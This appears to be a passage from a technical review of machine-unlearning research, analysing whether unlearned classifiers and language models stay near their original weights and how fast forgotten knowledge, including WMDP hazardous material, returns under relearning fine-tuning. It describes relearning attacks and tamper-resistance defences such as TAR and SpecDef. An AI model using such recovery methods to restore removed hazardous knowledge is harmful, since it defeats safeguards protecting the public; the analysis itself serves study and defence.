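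The retrained model's barrier is especially weak evidence about forgetting. The model started from the same random weights as the original and then trained separately. Frankle and colleagues usually found barriers between such networks even when both had trained on the same data. So a second model trained on all 50,000 images would probably have had a barrier too, even though it had forgotten nothing.

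Closeness alone was also not enough for these classifiers to recover accuracy on the forgotten images without gradient steps. Earlier researchers had found that rounding the weights of an unlearned language model to fewer bits could restore its knowledge, perhaps because unlearning had changed each weight so little that rounding returned it to its old value. Siddiqui and colleagues tried this on their classifiers, but accuracy on the forgotten images did not change until precision fell to about 8 bits, where the models collapsed. Some of the collapsed models scored 100% on the forgotten airplanes, but only because they labelled everything an airplane.

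### Forcing the weights apart

A correlation between distance and resistance to relearning across existing methods might not mean that distance causes the resistance. Methods that act on outputs may be fragile for another reason and also happen to move the weights little. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore built methods that deliberately create distance or a loss barrier.

Weight Distortion adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. In a model with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66.

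Weight Dist Reg rewards distance throughout training. Its objective amounts to minimising

L_retain(θ) − λ‖θ − θ0‖,

where λ sets the strength of the reward.

CBFT (connectivity-based fine-tuning) tries to build a barrier. It minimises

L_retain(θ) − 0.001 · L_all((θ0 + θ)/2),

where L_all is the loss on retained and forgotten images together. The second term makes the model halfway between the original and the current one as bad as possible. The experimenters dropped this term whenever its loss exceeded 50, since it could otherwise grow without limit.

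None of the three methods directly trains the final model to get the forgotten images wrong, and two of them never use those images. Any forgetting is a side effect of moving away from the original weights while training on the retain set preserves the model's other abilities. They are therefore a cleaner test than SCRUB or NegGrad+, because training against the forgotten images' labels cannot explain the results.

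Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved farthest and resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. CBFT produced a larger barrier than other methods but moved a fairly short distance, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less than those two. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicts resistance more reliably than the barrier does. They suggest that CBFT falls short because it acts on the model's outputs and affects the weights only indirectly.

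This conclusion about barriers depends mostly on one method. It also did not hold as clearly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. When the task was to forget atypical apples, CBFT resisted relearning well. The published distances are for CIFAR-10 only, so CBFT may have moved the weights farther on CIFAR-100, or the barrier may have mattered more there.

In a second set of trials, the experimenters kept the initial unlearning method fixed, as either SCRUB or circuit breakers, and then applied one of the new methods to the result. Weight Dist Reg and CBFT both made the models substantially more resistant to relearning. TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates relearning during training so that the model learns to withstand it. It added no resistance, although it had worked on language models and took about nine hours to run instead of two and a half. TAR's failure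 suggests that making the second round of training longer is not enough to help. CBFT's success here is a reason not to treat its weaker results elsewhere as proof that barriers are irrelevant.

### How long the unlearning has to run

A hundred epochs of unlearning took about two and a half hours, nearly as long as training the original model, so it saved little time over retraining. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore varied the number of epochs for two methods and measured accuracy on the forgotten airplane images before and after relearning on the retain set alone.

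| Epochs of unlearning | Catastrophic Forgetting, before | Catastrophic Forgetting, after | Weight Distortion, before | Weight Distortion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 43.50% | 61.07% |
| 3 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 49.00% | 61.66% |
| 10 | 94.50% | 99.28% | 52.75% | 61.38% |
| 30 | 77.75% | 93.63% | 53.25% | 60.69% |
| 50 | 60.00% | 82.16% | 50.50% | 59.64% |
| 100 | 41.75% | 66.14% | 45.75% | 58.59% |

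For Catastrophic Forgetting, accuracy after relearning falls from 99.99% to 66.14% as unlearning gets longer. In the first two rows, the model had not yet forgotten anything, so they don't show relearning. In later rows, the amount forgotten rises with the number of epochs. The fall is consistent with more weight decay producing more distance and less recovery, but the experimenters did not report the distance at each stage, so we can't tell from the table how much of the fall goes with distance.

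Weight Distortion scored 61.07% after one epoch, and 99 more epochs made little difference. This fits the distance account, since the noise moves the weights far at the start. The small remaining differences mean little, because the scores are consistent with a test on 400 images (the 500 forgotten images minus the 100 reserved for relearning), where 2.5 points is ten images in one run.

In the table, the models had forgotten about equally after 100 epochs of Catastrophic Forgetting (a score of 41.75%) and one epoch of Weight Distortion (43.50%). Relearning raised their scores to 66.14% and 61.07%, a gap of only about 20 images. Weight Distortion's advantage over Catastrophic Forgetting is therefore mainly that it unlearns faster. The contrast with SCRUB is larger, because SCRUB also began near 50% but recovered almost completely.

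Neither method meets the strict standard for complete unlearning. The retrained model stayed below 50% under the same fine-tuning, so even the best result in the table, 58.59%, is at least eight points too high. Some influence of the forgotten images apparently remained even after the weights had moved a distance of about 66.

Across the methods, the models most resistant to relearning also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. After 100 epochs, Weight Distortion scored 85.97%, compared with 93.79% for a model that had barely changed, and the relearning phase raised its score only to 89.64%. This complicates the interpretation, since a damaged model may do worse on all difficult images, forgotten or not. Accuracy on equally atypical images from the retain set would help separate general damage from resistance to relearning, but Siddiqui and colleagues do not report it.

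### Other networks and other data

The main contrast between vulnerable and resistant methods appeared in every setting that Siddiqui and colleagues tried, but the methods' order changed. On ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights, they reused the settings they had chosen for ResNet-18. Weight Dist Reg, one of the best methods on the smaller network, became vulnerable to relearning. The experimenters blame the transferred settings, and note that the model's accuracy on both test and forgotten images was out of line with the earlier results. (Their discussion ends by listing Weight Dist Reg among the robust methods on ResNet-34, probably a slip for Weight Distortion.)

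Whether this failure counts against the distance account depends on how far the model moved. If the reward for distance was too weak to move the larger network far, the account predicts easy recovery. If the model moved far and still recovered easily, the result is a counterexample. The experimenters give no distances for ResNet-34, so we can't tell which happened.

Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs, gave mixed results. Accuracy on the forgotten images was as follows:

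| Model | After unlearning | After relearning on the retain set | With 10 forgotten images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 67.53% | 63.53% | 64.16% |
| SCRUB | 85.71% | 93.40% | 94.21% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.03% | 78.86% | 81.09% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.42% | 73.87% | 75.77% |

After relearning, the two methods that create distance score closer to the retrained model than SCRUB does, as expected. But SCRUB and Weight Dist Reg had not unlearned properly, since both began more than 15 points above the retrained model. Weight Dist Reg then lost about ten points during relearning, so there was no recovery for it to resist. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the retrained model as staying close to 50% here, but it is above 63% in their figures. The scores after unlearning are all multiples of 1/77, which suggests a test on only 77 images. The ten-point fall would then be about eight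 images.

The choice of relearning data also mattered. For SCRUB on CIFAR-10, the experimenters replaced the retain set with unseen test images, and then with heavily compressed versions of those images. Both substitutes restored less accuracy on the forgotten images than the retain set did. The gap was widest when they added no forgotten images, and it shrank as they added more. They conclude that images from the original training work better for relearning than new images of the same kind.

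The gap may also come from a difference in the number of gradient steps. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and the retain set has 49,500, so ten epochs would be about 790 steps on the test images and 3,900 on the retain set. Siddiqui and colleagues do not say whether they matched the number of steps. Either way, the two runs started from the same unlearned model, at the same distance from the original, and recovered by different amounts. Distance therefore can't determine recovery without some account of the relearning data.

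### Distance or damage

The interventions show that pushing a model away from the original in these ways makes the forgotten images harder to recover. Each intervention also changes other things, so the results do not isolate distance as the cause.

Weight Distortion is the clearest case. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is large for a ResNet-18 because most of its weights are small. Under a common scheme for choosing random starting weights, their standard deviation is √(2/d), where d is the number of inputs to each unit. In the three widest layers, which hold over 60% of the weights, d is 4,608, so the standard deviation is about 0.021. The noise is therefore about as large as the starting weights in those layers. Adding it resembles a partial restart, after which only the retain set is available to rebuild what was lost.

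*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes this idea further. Its method repeatedly mixes the current weights with freshly drawn random ones, which combines the shrinking effect of weight decay with added noise. After enough rounds, the weights would be as good as newly initialised, and training them on the retain set would amount to retraining from scratch. As methods of this kind move the weights from the original model towards a complete restart, both the distance from the original and the destruction of stored information increase.

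Neuron permutation shows that distance alone does not determine how fast a model relearns. Reordering the neurons of the SCRUB model could put it far from the original, probably behind a loss barrier. But relearning would take exactly as many steps as before, because every gradient step on the reordered model is the same step with its entries rearranged. If distance predicts relearning in practice, it must be because unlearning methods usually disrupt the old computation more when they move the weights further. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection for language models, where random or destructive changes can also produce a large distance.

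Researchers already have tools that could separate distance from damage in real networks. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) argue in *WARP* that an unlearned model's closeness to the original leaks private information. The displacement of a lightly unlearned model is roughly a mixture of gradients from the forgotten and retained data, so an attacker with both models can use it to reconstruct forgotten images. Their defence moves the weights away from the original along symmetries, or in directions that barely affect the retained data, while also shrinking the gradients on the forgotten data. It cut attackers' advantage by up to 92% when they could see the weights. They did not test relearning. Researchers could directly test whether added distance slows recovery by applying only the symmetry moves, which leave the model's function unchanged, to a model unlearned with SCRUB and then fine-tuning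 it on the retain set.

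## Whether unlearned language models stay in the original basin

Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy along paths in weight space from an original image classifier to its unlearned versions. Few researchers have done the same with language models, so most of the support for premise 2 in those models comes from ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning.

### What fine-tuning leads us to expect

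Shared basins matter for model merging, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models to combine their skills. *USA* (2026), which proposes a way of training language agents for merging, explains that merging works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to lie in one connected region of low loss. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that if the models share a basin with their pretrained ancestor, loss stays fairly low along the lines between them.

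Fine-tuned models often, but not always, share a loss basin. The photograph classifiers that Neyshabur and colleagues studied in 2020 shared one, while the text classifiers in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) settled into several. Starting from the same weights makes a shared basin likely, and an unlearned model is even more closely related to the original because it starts from the original's weights.

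But those models were all trained to lower a loss, whereas unlearning raises one. Researchers sometimes assume that unlearned models share a basin too, without checking. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that image generators stay close to their pretrained weights after unlearning one concept each, and calls a shared basin "likely" because the models came from the same checkpoint.

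A small change to a model's weights stays inside a basin only if the basin is wide enough. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of models with seven to eight billion weights and reran standard benchmarks. Scores stayed the same up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. For one Qwen model, they found with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves the safety score intact in over 90% of directions. In a model with seven billion weights, that noise moves the weights a Euclidean distance of about 840, while changing every weight by 0.0001 moves them only about 8.

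Unlearning doesn't move the weights in a random direction, so it may have less room than that. Chen, Wei and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction, and every ability failed after a very short move along it. Fine-tuning directions fell between the random and most damaging ones. After ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, moving further in the same direction quickly destroyed the model's safety behaviour but left its mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. Unlearning similarly aims to remove one ability and keep the rest, so a model could plausibly leave the basin for one score while staying in the basin for the others.

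These flat-bottomed basins appear in scores that count each answer as right or wrong. When Chen, Wei and colleagues used benchmarks based on the probability of the correct answer, the landscape was smooth, without a flat floor or a sudden edge. The basins are also narrower in smaller models, and a Qwen model with half a billion weights had no clear basin.

### The line from the original to the unlearned model

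Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, carried out the most extensive tests of connectivity on unlearned language models. They examined three kinds of path:

- a straight line from the original model to an unlearned one
- a path, often a trained curve, between two unlearned models
- a straight line from a retrained model to an unlearned one

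Only the line from the original model tests premise 2 directly. Cheng and Amiri plotted benchmark scores along it and found very different patterns for retained and forgotten material. For much of the line, the blended model behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only once the weights passed some threshold. On MUSE, verbatim recall of the forgotten text fell before factual recall. On TOFU, word overlap with the forgotten answers likewise improved before the result of the statistical test that compares the model with a retrained one.

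They conclude that unlearning first suppresses the wording and only later removes the knowledge. The scoring method could produce much of this pattern. A model that always picks its most probable word gives the same answer until another word becomes more probable than the correct one, so a steady fall in probability can look like a threshold. Long passages also fail more easily than short answers. If a model gets each word right 95% of the time, independently, it completes a two-word answer 90% of the time but a 50-word passage only 8% of the time. Verbatim recall would then fall first even if all the stored material were weakening at the same rate.

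Either way, if forgetting appears only in the last third of the line, moving a third of the way back would undo it. The distance past that threshold might then predict relearning better than the total distance from the original model.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, looked at more than a single line. They evaluated models across flat slices of weight space containing the original model and several unlearned ones, using TOFU with 20 authors to forget and models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They combined forgetting and retention in one deviation score,

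D = 100 √(F² + (1 − R)²),

where F and R measure how easily the model completes forgotten and retained answers from their opening words. Lower is better, and a perfect unlearned model scores zero. Across each slice this score formed a single bowl, and unlearned models from different runs lay inside it. The training loss showed no such bowl. It changed steadily in one direction while the deviation score first improved and then got worse.

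This is a different kind of basin from the one in premise 2. An original model that can complete everything scores 100, and so does a ruined model that can complete nothing. The lowest point lies between them, where the model has forgotten enough but not too much, so the original model is on the side of this basin.

The score still gives some information about retention, because D can be low only if R is high. For a three-billion-weight Llama model unlearned with gradient difference, Yang and colleagues searched the triangle between the original and two unlearned models and found a blend that scored 25.19, so its R must be at least 0.748. Evidently, at least part of the space between these models has no high barrier in retained performance, although one good blend can't rule out a barrier elsewhere.

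Yang and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of the bowl, which treats ½D² as a convex quadratic near an ideal solution. Under that assumption no line can have a barrier, so the account assumes connectivity rather than explaining why it exists. But it does explain why the bowl is so wide. The score depends on only two numbers, F and R. Near a good solution, its curvature is approximately

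H ≈ 10⁴ GᵀG,

where G is a matrix with two rows, the gradients of F and 1 − R. Such a matrix has at most two directions of non-zero curvature, however many weights the model has. In every other direction the score is flat, to this approximation. Two models can therefore be far apart, and work differently inside, and still share this basin.

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) plots the loss around an original model and around versions of it unlearned with NPO, rather than the loss between them. The shapes are very similar on the retain set but differ much more on the forget set. We would expect similar shapes if the models were in one basin, but two separate basins can also have the same shape.

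Direct evidence for premise 2 in language models comes mainly from two groups' plots of benchmark scores. These plots make it plausible that the original and unlearned models share a basin for performance on retained material when the unlearning method has a term protecting that material. Yang and colleagues tested only methods of that kind, and they expect the basin to break down for models that have collapsed. Neither group reports the height of the retain-loss barrier between the original and unlearned models. That loss could rise without changing the scores, because a model can become less confident in its answers without changing them. If unlearning has worked, the two models by definition can't share a basin for the forget loss.

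### Paths between two unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri measured most of their barrier heights on paths between two models unlearned from the same original. They require the retain loss to stay low and the forget loss to stay high along these paths, so a barrier on the forget side is a stretch where the unlearned knowledge partly returns. They evaluated 16 evenly spaced models on each path.

Smooth paths were common when the two runs differed only in their random seed. On MUSE, models unlearned with NPO and its simplified version, SimNPO, stayed connected while forgetting well. For gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU, some of the smooth paths joined models that had unlearned poorly.

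Barriers were also smaller for larger models and larger forget sets. The figures below are heights above the worse endpoint. They use only forget-set scores because scores on retained material hardly varied in most cases. The mean barrier averages this height over the whole path, counting stretches below the worse endpoint as zero.

| Weights in the model | Largest barrier, forgetting 1% | Largest, 5% | Largest, 10% | Mean barrier, forgetting 1% | Mean, 5% | Mean, 10% |
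|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 18.1 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 9.6 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 8 billion | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Cheng and Amiri note that the smoother paths in large models came with worse unlearning, so the smoothness may not mean that these models have simpler landscapes. If neither endpoint has forgotten much, the scores have little room to get worse between them, and a barrier of zero is easy to achieve. The barrier also varied with the difficulty of the forget set. The largest barrier was 18.5 for a set chosen to be hard and 10.3 for an easy one.

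They then changed how they trained the endpoints, using curriculum learning and second-order optimisation. Curriculum learning presents examples in a planned order, and second-order optimisation uses estimates of the loss's curvature as well as its gradient.

| Training of the two endpoints | Mean barrier | Largest barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary, different seeds | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Both with curriculum learning | 0.7 | 2.2 |
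| Both second-order | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| One with curriculum learning, one without | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| One second-order, one first-order | 1.8 | 8.1 |

Mixing procedures roughly tripled the largest barrier, and Cheng and Amiri infer that the endpoints probably lie in different basins, but they give no cutoff for how large a barrier must be to show this. The 8.8 here is less than half the 18.1 for the smallest model and forget set in the earlier table, although 8.8 is an average and 18.1 is for a single setting. On their classification tasks, however, gradient ascent with and without curriculum learning gave well-connected models.

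A failed search for a curve is weak evidence of separate basins, because the search can miss a good path that exists. This happened with Bad Teaching, a method that trains a classifier to imitate an incompetent network on the forget set. The straight line was already smooth, but the search for a curve failed to converge.

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) compares a model unlearned on the full forget set with another unlearned on a coreset, a small part of that set. Unlearning effectiveness stayed nearly constant along the straight line between the two models' weights, a path that can be tested without a search. This was especially true for coresets of 5% and 10%.

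These results show that separate unlearning runs often end in the same region, but the original model could still lie outside it, separated by a barrier of higher loss. If two unlearned models do share a convex basin with the original, the line between them must also stay in that basin.

### Why one basin can contain very different privacy leakage

Along one curve connecting two RMU models on the MUSE news data, recall of the forgotten text and performance on retained text barely changed, while the privacy-leakage score swung between +100 and −100.

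The swing is less strange than it looks, because the score comes from a membership-inference attack, which can pick up small differences in loss. Let A be the chance that the attack ranks a random forgotten text as more familiar than a random text the model never saw. Leaving aside its sign, MUSE's score is

100 × (A_u − A_r) / A_r,

where A_u belongs to the unlearned model and A_r to the retrained one. Suppose A_r is 0.5, the value for guessing, and unseen texts all have a loss of 3.0. If unlearning leaves every forgotten text at 2.9, the attack ranks every pair correctly, A_u is 1 and the score is 100. If it leaves them at 3.1, A_u is 0 and the score is −100. The average loss has changed by only 0.2, and a test of recall might not register any change. But an attacker who knows which way the difference runs can identify the forgotten texts in both cases.

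The same problem can affect ordinary abilities. With Bad Teaching on a set of texts about drug interactions, accuracy on the forgotten examples stayed steady along the curve, while accuracy on retained and test examples varied a lot. A claim that two models share a basin therefore covers only the scores measured along the path. The models may still store the forgotten material differently or relearn it at different speeds.

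### The line from the retrained model

To see whether unlearning imitates retraining, Cheng and Amiri interpolated linearly between the weights of a retrained model and those of models unlearned with each method. On TOFU, forgetting scores did not change smoothly along the line for any method except NPO, even when the two endpoints were about equally capable. They conclude that the other methods reach low scores by a different mechanism from retraining, based on earlier evidence that linearly connected models compute their answers in similar ways.

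This comparison is fairer than the one for image classifiers because TOFU's reference model normally starts from the same pretrained weights as the unlearned models. A loss barrier between them is therefore less likely to come only from different random initializations.

The scores on retained material are a bigger problem for the argument from closeness. Except with gradient ascent, general performance stayed fairly stable along the line between the retrained and unlearned models. If the original model shares a basin with the unlearned model for these scores, the retrained model may well be in it too, although it never learned the forgotten facts. In that case, we can't infer from a shared basin whether the unlearned model still holds those facts.

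NPO's resemblance to retraining doesn't prove erasure either. When Cheng and Amiri fine-tuned an NPO model on general Wikipedia text, its forgetting of WMDP's cybersecurity material faded quickly. This doesn't contradict the connectivity result, which comes from a different benchmark, TOFU. Still, linear connection to a retrained model is a doubtful substitute for a relearning test.

If two unlearned models both recall almost nothing, recall may stay near zero along the line between them, whatever mechanism each uses. This could explain why gradient ascent, which can reduce a model to gibberish, was smoothly connected to every other method on MUSE's recall scores for forgotten text. Cheng and Amiri interpret that result as a sign of similar mechanisms.

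Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, found a clear loss barrier between an original image classifier and a retrained one. They used federated learning, in which several clients train on their own data and a server averages the results. One of ten clients asked for its data to be forgotten. They moved the weights of the original CIFAR-10 classifier in fixed steps towards those of a model retrained without that client. The loss rose sharply and then fell gradually, so they concluded that the two models lie in different basins.

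The reported distances suggest that forgetting was not the cause. In a related experiment, one retrained model was 141.8 from the original and 141.9 from another retrained model, although neither retrained model had seen the client's data. The two retrained models' weight vectors were almost perpendicular. Perpendicular vectors of length 100 are 141.4 apart, so these distances are what we would expect between unrelated models with weight vectors of about that length. Low-loss straight lines between networks typically require shared early training or aligned neurons, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes, and separately retrained networks have neither.

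The federated barrier is therefore weak evidence about forgetting, as is the barrier Siddiqui and colleagues found for their retrained classifier. The federated barrier is also weak evidence about language models that begin unlearning at the original weights. Wei and colleagues' own unlearning method is a better candidate for leaving the basin, because it resets a large share of the weights (40% in one effective setting) to new random values before fine-tuning on the remaining clients.

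### Averaging unlearned models

If unlearned models share a basin, their average should also be a working model. Cheng and Amiri took three evenly spaced models from a trained curve and averaged them with the two endpoints. On the WMDP material to be forgotten, the original model scored 63.7%, an NPO model 24.1% and the averaged model 21.5%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the drop from 24.1% to 21.5% doesn't clearly show better forgetting.

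When the models were fine-tuned on the Wikipedia text to test relearning, the averaged model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions stayed low for longer than the ordinary NPO model's. Cheng and Amiri attribute this to a smoother loss landscape.

Extra training is another possible reason. The curve has a trained control point, θ_M, as well as its endpoints θ₁ and θ₂. If the three samples are at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the average works out as

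0.375θ₁ + 0.375θ₂ + 0.25θ_M.

A quarter of the average thus comes from weights that received further training after the two unlearning runs finished. An ordinary NPO model given the same amount of extra training would be a fairer comparison.

Yang and colleagues merged models without training a curve and saw no consistent gain. On TOFU, their merged models resisted relearning sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than individually tuned ones. They attribute the variation to tuned models that had forgotten too much or too little to begin with. The contrast fits the extra-training explanation, but the two groups also made their models forget different material and used different relearning tests.

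Neither result shows whether distance from the original model affects relearning time. A plain average of two unlearned models can't be farther from the original than the more distant of the two, and is usually closer. That guarantee doesn't hold with a trained control point, and Cheng and Amiri do not report how far their averaged model had moved. If it was closer to the original than the NPO model and still relearned more slowly, it would be a counterexample to the claim that distance predicts relearning time.

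## How many steps recovery takes in theory

Premise 3 is that an unlearned model close to the original, in the same basin, needs only a few gradient steps to express the forgotten knowledge again. For simple losses, we can calculate the number of steps exactly. Distance from the original is one of several factors that determine this number, and under plain gradient descent it has only a weak effect.

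### Relearning time and the relearning curve

In symbols, the relearning time is

T = min{ t : Φ(θ_t) ≤ τ }.

Here θ_t is the model after t steps of relearning from θu, Φ is its error or loss on the forgotten material, and τ is the threshold. The area under the relearning curve instead adds up the remaining error at every step:

A = Σ_t [ Φ(θ_t) − Φ* ],

where Φ* is the level that relearning eventually reaches.

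Two models can have the same relearning time but different areas. Suppose both start with an error of 75% and reach zero at step 100. One drops to 20% after its first step and stays there until step 100, while the other stays at 75%. Their areas are about 21 and 75. The area needs no threshold, but it depends on both how fast a model relearns and how much it had forgotten at the start. A model that begins with a 10% error will have a small area even if it relearns slowly.

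Both measures depend on how the experimenter runs the training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted relearning steps on WMDP's biosecurity questions for unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Their runs apparently ended when accuracy reached about 60% or after 510 steps.

| Unlearning method | Lowest learning rate | 5 times that rate | 10 times | 30 times |
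|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 510 (accuracy 55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 510 (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, no model from any of the three methods got back to 60%. At five times that rate, the RMU model needed 40 steps, and raising the rate another sixfold only reduced this to 23. A relearning time therefore means little unless the learning rate is also reported. Relearning also depends on the data, since the SCRUB classifiers in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments recovered more from the retain set than from new images of the same kind.

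### Recovery in a quadratic bowl

The simplest loss with a minimum is a quadratic bowl,

L(x) = ½λx²,

where x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. Let the original model sit at the bottom of the forget loss, and let unlearning move it a distance d up the side. Relearning is then gradient descent from x = d. The gradient is λx, so each step with learning rate η gives

x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x,

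and after t steps the remaining displacement is

x_t = d(1 − ηλ)^t.

The loss reaches a target ε when x has fallen to √(2ε/λ). Solving for t gives

T = ln( d√(λ/2ε) ) / ( −ln(1 − ηλ) ) ≈ (1/ηλ) · ln( d√(λ/2ε) ),

where the approximation holds when ηλ is small. With η = 0.1 and a target loss of 0.005, three cases work out as follows.

| Distance | Curvature | Starting loss | Distance at the target loss | Steps |
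|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | about 2,300 |

Moving the model ten times as far adds only 22 steps each time. Making the bowl a hundred times shallower multiplies the steps by about 50. The first and last cases start with the same loss, so a test of forgetting would not distinguish them, but one takes about a hundred times as long to reverse as the other.

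A real model has many directions, each with its own curvature. Near a minimum, we can split the displacement into components d_k along these directions, and the loss after t steps is

L_t = ½ Σ_k λ_k d_k² (1 − ηλ_k)^{2t}.

Two unlearned models at distance 10 could then take 44 and 2,300 steps to relearn, if one had moved along a steep direction and the other along a shallow one. Along the same direction, a more distant model does take longer to relearn, so distance has some predictive value. But relearning time grows only logarithmically with distance, and differences in direction can easily hide that growth.

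A higher learning rate speeds up the shallow directions, but the steepest direction limits it, because gradient descent diverges when η exceeds 2/λ_max. The difficulty of training therefore depends on the condition number, κ = λ_max/λ_min. For a bowl-shaped loss, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives the standard guarantee

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖θ_start − θ*‖²,

where θ* is the minimum. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use κ to analyse which linear models will be hard to fine-tune on a harmful task, and add terms to pre-training that control it. A high κ is necessary for slow training but not sufficient, as *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out, because the guarantee covers the worst possible displacement. If the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, κ is 100, but with η = 1 a displacement along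 the steep direction disappears in one step.

Distance has a stronger effect in guarantees that assume less about the loss. Rosati and colleagues cite one for Nesterov's method, an accelerated form of gradient descent. If the loss is convex and its curvature is never above Λ, the method gets within ε of the minimum in at most about

√(2Λd²/ε) − 1

steps. With Λ = 1 and ε = 0.005, that is 19 steps for a distance of 1 and 199 for a distance of 10, so the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to distance. For losses that are not convex, they give a bound for gradient descent to find a nearly level point, and it grows with the square of the distance. These are worst-case figures, and actual runs may be much faster.

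Steeper curvature raises the step count in these formulas but lowers it in the table, because the table holds the learning rate fixed. The formulas assume that whoever trains the model picks the best stable rate, which must be smaller when a direction is steep.

Rosati and colleagues use this to slow down training deliberately. They doubt that increasing the distance in weight space would work, because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks and earlier attempts with gradient ascent failed. Their method, SpecDef, enlarges the dominant singular values of some weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. This makes training much slower. They prove that someone with enough knowledge of the method can restore fast training, though the resources needed grow linearly with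 model size. SpecDef removes no knowledge, so slow relearning after it is not evidence of erasure.

### Why Adam changes the answer

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical recent size. While the gradient keeps the same sign, the weight therefore moves by about η per step, whether the slope is steep or gentle. If it moved by exactly η each time, the three cases in the table would take 9, 99 and 90 steps instead of 22, 44 and about 2,300. The number of steps is then roughly proportional to distance and depends very little on curvature. This is a simplification, since real gradients are noisy and Adam can overshoot near the minimum.

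Language-model researchers generally fine-tune with Adam or a similar optimizer, so distance is more likely to predict relearning time in their experiments than it is for gradient descent in a bowl-shaped loss. But the L2 norm may be the wrong distance. If each step moves every weight by a fixed amount, the time to return depends on the weight that has farthest to go. For example, if unlearning changes every weight by 0.0001 and relearning uses a rate of 10⁻⁵, the return takes about ten steps for a model of any size, although the L2 distance grows with the number of weights. If the same L2 distance came from only one weight in a hundred, each of those weights would have moved ten times as far and would need about a hundred steps. RMU, which changes only three layers, could therefore take longer to reverse than its L2 distance suggests.

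### The nearest model that has the knowledge

These calculations assume that relearning leads back to θ0. If no step is longer than s, getting back takes at least d/s steps. But relearning succeeds as soon as it reaches any model that passes the threshold, and that model may be much closer. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, call the smallest weight change that restores the knowledge the relearn margin. With m for the margin,

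m ≤ d,

because the original model itself has the knowledge. A small displacement therefore guarantees that a short route exists, but a large one does not rule out an even shorter route to somewhere else.

The network with two weights shows how misleading d can be. Its loss is (ab − 1)², and the original model is at (1, 1). Suppose one unlearned model is at (1, 0) and another is at (10, 0). Both output zero for every input and have a loss of 1, but their distances from the original are 1 and 9.06. At a learning rate of 0.005, the farther model relearns perfectly in one step, moving to (10, 0.1), while the nearer model needs about 165 steps to reduce its loss to 0.005. The relearn margins predict this order correctly, since the nearest perfect solution is 0.1 away from (10, 0) and 0.8 away from (1, 0). After relearning, the farther model is still 9.04 from the original.

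The margin is hard to measure in a large model because doing so requires searching every direction in weight space. The distance the weights move in a successful relearning run is only an upper limit on the margin.

### Relearning convergence delay

In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo use the area under the relearning curve to score unlearning methods. They train the unlearned model on the forget set itself and define the delay as

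RCD = ∫₀^∞ [ Φ(θ_t) − Φ* ] dt.

For image classifiers, they approximate this by relearning for 100 epochs and adding up the classification error after each epoch. In one comparison, the retrained model scored 44.91, random relabelling 30.82, SCRUB 8.37 and plain fine-tuning on the retain set 4.32.

SCRUB's low score agrees with its near-complete recovery in the experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues. Random relabelling's score is more surprising, because in those experiments it moved the weights least and also recovered almost completely. The results need not conflict, because one group relearned from the forget set and the other mainly from the retain set, and a high starting error also lengthens the measured delay.

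Tran and Woo prove an upper limit on the delay. Under gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ_max, each step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining excess loss, so

L_t − L* ≤ e^{−t/κ} (L_start − L*).

Adding this up over time gives

RCD ≤ κ(L_start − L*).

The limit on the number of steps is the condition number κ on the forget set times the loss that relearning has to remove, and it does not include distance from the original model. The fresh random weights in the paper's unlearning method are meant to raise κ, since untrained networks usually have higher condition numbers than trained ones.

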